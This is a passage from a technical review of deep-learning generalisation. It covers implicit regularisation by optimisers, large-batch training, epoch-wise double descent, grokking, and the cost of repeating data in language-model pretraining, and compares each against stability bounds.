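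The optimiser matters more in wider networks. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 300 or 600 examples, doubling the hidden layer's width increased the advantage of small-batch training by 3 to 8 percentage points, although results varied considerably between runs. The advantage that Yang and colleagues found for typical networks was larger in narrow networks and, in one of their examples, disappeared in sufficiently wide ones. Peleg and Hein's results also suggest that the optimiser's role grows with width. Modern networks are much wider than any of these, so the optimiser could matter more for them, unless larger datasets offset the effect.

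### Theorems about random networks

Random networks can generalise even without an optimiser, as Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved for networks of rectified linear units. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples to within a small tolerance τ. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could already explain the data, then with high probability the large network's predictions are off by more than τ on a fraction of new inputs of order at most

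wdWD/n,

ignoring logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. The proof uses the fact that one can extend the small network to the large size in a huge number of ways without noticeably changing what it computes. Solutions that behave like the small network therefore take up a large share of the space.

The bound is far from practical. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 100, D = 10, 784 inputs between 0 and 1, weights between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.01, the explicit formula gives about 19 with 50,000 examples, even if its leading constant is only 1. It would fall below 1 only with almost a million examples. The theorem also covers wrong labels that the network has to memorise. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the bound is of order Wε for suitably deep networks, so at a width of 100 it is vacuous once 1% of the labels are wrong.

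In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved that in matrix factorisation, guess and check generalises worse as the factors become wider, and gradient descent generalises better than guess and check. But greater depth improves guess and check. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for depth in image networks, so the architecture's contribution depends on the problem as well as on the size of the network.

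### Estimating the preference directly

Rudoler and colleagues use the gradient of the training loss where training ends to estimate the optimiser's implicit regularisation, which comparing accuracies does not reveal. Suppose the loss is (w − 2)²/2 and training stops early at w = 1.5. The gradient there is −0.5, so 1.5 does not minimise the loss. It would minimise the loss plus a penalty λw²/2 if the penalty's gradient, 1.5λ, were 0.5, which gives λ = 1/3. With many weights, there is one equation per weight, and the researchers choose the penalty that best fits them all.

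The researcher must choose the type of penalty in advance, and can then check how much of the squared loss gradient the fitted penalty explains. A stronger check is to retrain with the estimated penalty in place of the technique under study and see whether the weights are the same. Rudoler and colleagues used the method to measure how dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights in deep networks, and found that the effect varied with the dropout rate and the architecture.

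The method cannot detect every form of implicit regularisation. In the two-parameter example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest solution, (1, 2), because of the starting point and the shape of the model. The loss gradient at that solution is zero, so the estimated penalty would also be zero. Comparing each step with the loss gradient would not help, because full-batch gradient descent follows that gradient exactly. The same difficulty arises for any network that fits its training set exactly, unless the method can use earlier parts of the run.

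In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which they could calculate which solutions training favours. A network with two linear layers is trained to return its input unchanged, using labels that contain random noise. The network does this perfectly if the first layer multiplies the input by an invertible matrix A and the second multiplies the result by the inverse of A. The expected loss is the same for every A, so any consistent choice of A must come from the training procedure.

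With one input, the model is uvx with label noise, and SGD drifted to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1, as the theory of gradient noise predicts. With several inputs, the predicted solution has the smallest average squared gradient, which depends on how the noise is spread over the outputs. If one output has 16 times as much label noise as another, the first layer should stretch that direction twice as much, and the second layer should undo the difference. Networks with 16 inputs closely matched the theory after two million steps. Arditi and colleagues did not prove that SGD must converge to these solutions.

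They then wrote each layer's weights (its difference from the identity) as a product of two matrices. The network could still represent the same functions, but SGD now drove these weights to zero, so each layer returned its input unchanged. The solution SGD reaches therefore depends on how the network is parameterised, and one cannot always separate the optimiser's contribution from the architecture's. In this problem, which solution SGD reaches does not affect test error, because all the solutions compute the same function.

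## Test error in long training runs

With more epochs, test error can keep falling long after a network fits its training set, or it can rise, and in some networks it rises and then falls again. A stability bound that grows with training time is just loose in some of these runs, but in others longer training does cause overfitting.

### Large batches and the number of updates

A dispute about how batch size affects test error turned into one about training time. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost equally well, but the large-batch networks did worse on test data, which included TIMIT (recorded speech) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories).

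| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Fully connected | TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% |

Researchers often call this difference between small and large batches the "generalization gap", although it is not the gap between test and training loss. The test accuracy of the large-batch networks did not peak and then decline, so Keskar and colleagues ruled out overtraining and concluded that stopping early would not help. They attributed the difference to sharp minima and believed that the noise of small batches helps training escape them.

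Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suggested a simpler cause: large-batch training makes fewer updates. Over the same number of epochs, training with batches of 4,096 makes 32 times fewer updates than training with batches of 128. They used SGD with momentum and changed the large-batch training in three stages. They first multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of the large batch size to the small one. They then changed batch normalisation to use averages over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch. Finally, they multiplied the number of epochs by the same ratio, so that large-batch and small-batch training made the same number of updates.

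| Network | Data | Small batches | Large batches | Larger steps | Changed normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
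| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

With equal numbers of updates, large batches matched or beat small ones on five networks and came within 0.2 percentage points on the sixth. The extra updates accounted for only part of the improvement. For the ResNet-44, the first two changes recovered 4.4 points without additional epochs, and longer training added 2.6.

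Keskar and colleagues had also trained until the loss stopped improving, but the deficit remained. The timing of the extra training may explain why their result differed from that of Hoffer and colleagues, who extended the early phase, when the step size is still large. Validation error often stayed flat during this phase, and practitioners would normally have lowered the step size. Continuing with a large step size led to a larger improvement once it was lowered.

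During the early phase, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew like log t, where t is the number of updates. Hoffer and colleagues compared this to a random walk over hilly ground, where the height of the hills grows in proportion to the distance travelled. Crossing a hill takes time exponential in its height, so the distance grows only logarithmically. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 updates, log t doubles, while the upper bound on this distance in the stability proofs, ηL times the number of steps, grows 1,000-fold. Another possible explanation comes from Soudry and colleagues' result that the weights of a linear classifier trained on separable data also grow like log t.

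Hoffer and colleagues contrasted their findings with Hardt and colleagues' advice to train fast. For batches of k examples, the convex stability bound is 2L²ηK/k after K epochs. The full set of changes multiplies the learning rate η by √32 and the number of epochs K by 32, which makes the bound 181 times as large as for the original large-batch training. The ResNet-44's validation error nevertheless fell from 13.9% to 6.9%.

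Researchers still disagree about whether longer training closes the generalisation gap for very large batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes ImageNet training by Goyal and colleagues with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. They raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, building up to it gradually at the start of training. Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, cite other work in which neither longer training nor larger steps closed the gap. They propose that large batches make the signals inside a network more redundant, which hinders optimisation. In Geiping and colleagues' full-batch experiments, matching SGD required other changes as well as longer training.

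### Test error that falls twice

In some networks, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, called this "epoch-wise double descent". They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, using Adam and data augmentation. Before training, they gave 20% of the images a wrong label and kept those labels fixed throughout.

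The effect of further training on test error depended on the size of the network. In small networks that never came close to fitting the training set, test error fell throughout. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error peaked around the time they began to fit every example, and then fell again. When 10% of the labels were wrong, test error in large networks could end below its first minimum, and stopping at that minimum would then have given a worse network.

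To explain this, "Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Training for more epochs increases this number. The paper conjectures that extra complexity can raise test error when this number is close to the size of the training set, and lowers test error when it is well below or well above that size. A network that can barely fit the data has few ways to do so, and fitting wrong labels makes its predictions on other examples worse. When the network has more capacity, training can find a fit that includes the wrong labels but does less damage to other predictions. The conjecture is informal because it does not specify how close the number must be to the training set size for extra complexity to do harm, or what counts as "almost zero".

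The same pattern appeared with SGD in a five-layer convolutional network, so it is not specific to Adam. The pattern depends heavily on label noise. The epoch-wise experiments mostly show a clear second descent with wrong labels, and more noise makes the peak higher. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that, with 20% wrong labels, convolutional networks above a certain width recovered from the peak, while narrower ones did not within 4,000 epochs.

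During the second descent, training error is already close to zero, so the generalisation gap nearly equals the test error and shrinks with more epochs. Practitioners who stop early may never see the rise or the second descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues, for similar reasons, that double descent has little practical relevance.

### Grokking

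The longest delays between fitting the training set and predicting new examples occur in small mathematical tasks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible equations as the training set. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting the symbol embeddings.

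Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. With a batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 epochs. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so the run could have looked like ordinary overfitting for more than 10,000 epochs.

That run used Adam without weight decay, so grokking does not require an explicit penalty. Weight decay still helps: in another task, combining permutations of five objects, training with it needed less than half as many examples to generalise within 100,000 steps as training with most other changes. Gradient noise also helped, although some full-batch runs generalised without it. The step size had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten.

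The time to generalise also depends on the size of the training set. When the set contained 25 to 30% of all the equations, removing one percentage point increased the median time by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. With larger training sets, validation accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy. On some operations, the network did not generalise within the allowed time even when trained on 95% of the equations.

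Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to the size of the weights. The curve of training loss against the length of the weight vector looks like an L, with low loss at every length above some value. The curve for test loss looks like a U, with low loss only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly and generalise only much later, once its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on mathematical tasks. This suggests that extreme delays depend on the starting point and on how fast the weights can change, and are not an inevitable result of long training.

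Long training can also undo the improvement. Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026), in *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, simulated a model with two quantum bits that fitted its training set after 184 epochs and generalised after about 5,500. They measured the average change in loss from leaving one example out of training. This change fell sharply as the model began to generalise, so the model's stability improved with training time. Much later, test error rose again while the training loss stayed flat, and a weak penalty on the weights prevented this rise. Unlike the training points, the test points all lay close to the ideal boundary between the classes, so the test error here overstates the effect on an ordinary test set.

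### A hundred epochs or a hundred times more data

The most direct way to measure the harm from repeating data is to train a second network on fresh data for the same number of steps. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) did this for image classification in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They trained one network for 100 passes over 50,000 images and an otherwise identical one for a single pass over 5 million. CIFAR-10 has too few images for the single pass, so they used an image generator to make 6 million similar ones and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate.

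"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" compares a network that reuses a fixed set of training examples with one that gets new examples at every step. It splits the first network's test error into the second's test error and the difference between the two, called the bootstrap error. Both networks train under the same conditions until the first repeats an example, so the difference comes entirely from reuse. The paper's main measure is soft-error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

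For a range of standard networks and step sizes, training repeatedly on 50,000 pictures led to a final soft-error very close to that from training on 100 times as many. In a further 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the two soft-errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Repeating pictures was thus almost as good as having more of them, even though the generalisation gap could be large. In the constructed problems with kinks, by contrast, a second epoch could undo the benefit of the first.

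The comparison ends once the first network's training error falls to 1%. After that, its test error hardly changes, while the network with fresh data keeps improving. Larger training sets delay this point and reduce the difference between the networks before it. So does data augmentation, which usually makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers note that the difference can be large in linear regression and during epoch-wise double descent. The result supports repeating data until the network has nearly fitted it, but provides little evidence about the thousands of epochs that could follow.

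The test loss became much higher with repeated data because the weights kept growing, as in Soudry and colleagues' run of 4,000 epochs.

Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest that researchers could study implicit regularisation by asking how quickly SGD lowers the population risk, instead of which exact fit it selects. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions and more. Both nearly fitted 50,000 pictures, but the convolutional network did better on new ones. It also learned faster when no picture was repeated, and this difference accounted for its advantage. Researchers would still have to explain why reusing examples does so little damage.

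### The stability bounds for this run

The experiments used initial step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 over 100 epochs. Under some assumptions, these settings are enough to compare the experiments with the stability bounds. The table assumes a batch size of k = 128, a constant step size and a loss between 0 and 1. The convex bound is 2L²ηK/k, where K = 100 is the number of epochs. The last column uses the non-convex argument for constant steps, with L = 1, a smoothness constant of β = 1 and random batches, and includes the chance that SGD samples the differing example late in training.

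| Step size | Convex bound, L = 1 | Convex bound, L = 10 | Non-convex bound reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 16 | 1.1 epochs |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 3 epochs |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 26 epochs |

The networks' losses are not convex and nobody measured L, so the convex values for L = 1 are not guarantees, even though they look reasonable. The bound is proportional to L², so gradients ten times larger make it 100 times larger. If the step size fell linearly to zero over the run, the convex values would halve.

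The non-convex argument gives no useful guarantee for 100 epochs at any of these step sizes. Even β = 1 is favourable to the bound, since at η = 0.1 the edge of stability corresponds to a curvature of about 20. With β = 10, the bound for the smallest step size reaches 1 within four epochs.

By comparison, a Wide-ResNet trained on 50,000 of the generated images misclassified only 8.8% of the real CIFAR-10 test images, so the non-convex bound is extremely loose here. The gap between training and test error does grow during such a run, but mainly because training error falls to 1% while test error falls less.

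### Repeated text in language models

How often to repeat data has become a more pressing question for language models. Pretraining, their longest training stage, teaches them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* reports that the amount of training text grew from fewer than 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, a 2025 model, and cites a projection that developers could use up the public supply by 2028. Researchers have traditionally assumed a single pass when planning pretraining, but developers increasingly repeat data. The number of passes cannot be worked out from a total such as 36 trillion without knowing how many of the tokens are distinct.

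In 2023, the standard advice was that four epochs are safe. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computation, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh text. They also fitted a formula in which n tokens repeated for K epochs are worth

n · [1 + 15.39 (1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.39))]

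fresh tokens. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and no number of repeats is worth more than 16.4 times. Under this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, and it has the same value however large the dataset is. Later experiments contradict both implications.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* tested how dataset size affects the value of repeated text by training a model of 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. The number of epochs at which repetition was still 75% as effective as fresh text grew with the logarithm of the dataset size, from about four to about six over this range.

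Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that repetition can do harm. They compared every run that repeated text with two others, one that made a single pass over the same text and one that used fresh text for the same number of steps. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones, and the value then declined. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. By their fitted formula, giving the same model ten times as much distinct text roughly doubles the number of epochs this takes.

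The table shows when test loss began to rise. Larger models overfitted sooner when every model was trained on the same text, but not when the amount of text grew with model size.

| Distinct text | Model size (parameters) | Epochs at the lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens from the web | 14 to 59 million | no clear rise within 64 epochs |
| 1 billion tokens from the web | 127 million | 15.3 |
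| 1 billion tokens from the web | 2 billion | 3.6 |
| 2.5 tokens per parameter, from the web | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| 2.5 tokens per parameter, computer code | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.1, falling to 2.5 |

When trained on the 1 billion tokens, models with 1 or 2 billion parameters were worse after 32 epochs than after one. The smaller models that overfitted still did better than after one epoch. These results help to reconcile earlier studies that seemed to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The lowest test loss shows when to stop, but further epochs can waste compute for a long time before they make a model worse than it was after one epoch.

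For models of 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss compared with fresh text was approximately

0.0203 · [(K − 1) · parameters / distinct tokens]^1.07

bits per byte, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. A model with 300 million parameters would lose about 0.018 from four epochs on 1 billion tokens, but only 0.003 from four epochs on 5 billion. The formula describes the cost of replacing fresh text with repeats. If no fresh text is available, more epochs can still be worthwhile even when this cost is substantial.

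### Regularisation and the order of repeats

Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, while stronger regularisation allows more repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared a standard weight decay of 0.1 with a strong one of 1.0. The stronger setting reduced the penalty for repeated data in the paper's fitted formula by about 70%. It gave a worse loss when the models made only one pass through the data, so it helps only when data are scarce relative to computation. The best weight decay therefore rises with more computation or less data. Even then, for a fixed amount of text, more repetition is counterproductive beyond a certain level of computation.

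Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train a model when text is limited but computation is not. Under standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual value, and combining the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the loss further. They estimate that, with all their changes, training on 200 million tokens could match a baseline that uses 5.17 times as much text. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, the changes improved data efficiency 17.5-fold over ordinary continued training.

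Weight decay also lowers the stability bounds, but these experiments do not test whether greater stability is the reason it helps.

The order of the repeats also matters, even if the model sees every token equally often. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with training that repeated each block of text several times in a row. Repeating blocks in a row raised test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly eliminated the gap between test and training loss, which in this case was a sign of poor learning. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

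How soon test loss starts to rise also depends on the type of text. In a model with 59 million parameters, 16 epochs on computer code left the test loss 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss on books had not started to rise. Splitting words into tokens differently each time they appear lowered the loss by 0.154 after 16 epochs of web text, but raised it slightly in runs of up to four epochs.

### Where growth in the bound matches real overfitting

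Test loss rises when language models are trained past their best epoch, so the growth of the bounds with training time is not just a weakness of the proofs. Chai and Xiong measured how much higher the loss is after training on repeated text than on fresh text. This difference is almost proportional to the number of extra epochs divided by the amount of distinct text. Lei and Ying's bound for convex problems whose lowest risk is zero has a similar form, K/n. The resemblance may be accidental, because their theorem covers SGD on convex losses, whereas Chai and Xiong trained transformers with Adam and a related optimiser and did not measure the generalisation gap.

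Repeating data does more harm in models with more parameters, but most stability bounds leave out the number of parameters. For a fixed number of epochs, the convex bound for constant steps does not improve with more data, although real models do. This bound also depends only on the total step size applied to each example, so it would be the same for ordinary epochs and for blocks repeated in a row, even though their test losses differ greatly.

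For image networks, the bound and test error rise together only during part of training. When networks are trained on data with wrong labels, test error rises after its minimum in medium-sized networks and rises temporarily in larger ones. Additional epochs lowered test error in Hoffer and colleagues' longer runs, in the second descent, and in the late phase of grokking, while the convex formula continued to grow. None of these runs meets the theorems' assumptions, so the formula would not have been a valid guarantee even where it rose with test error.
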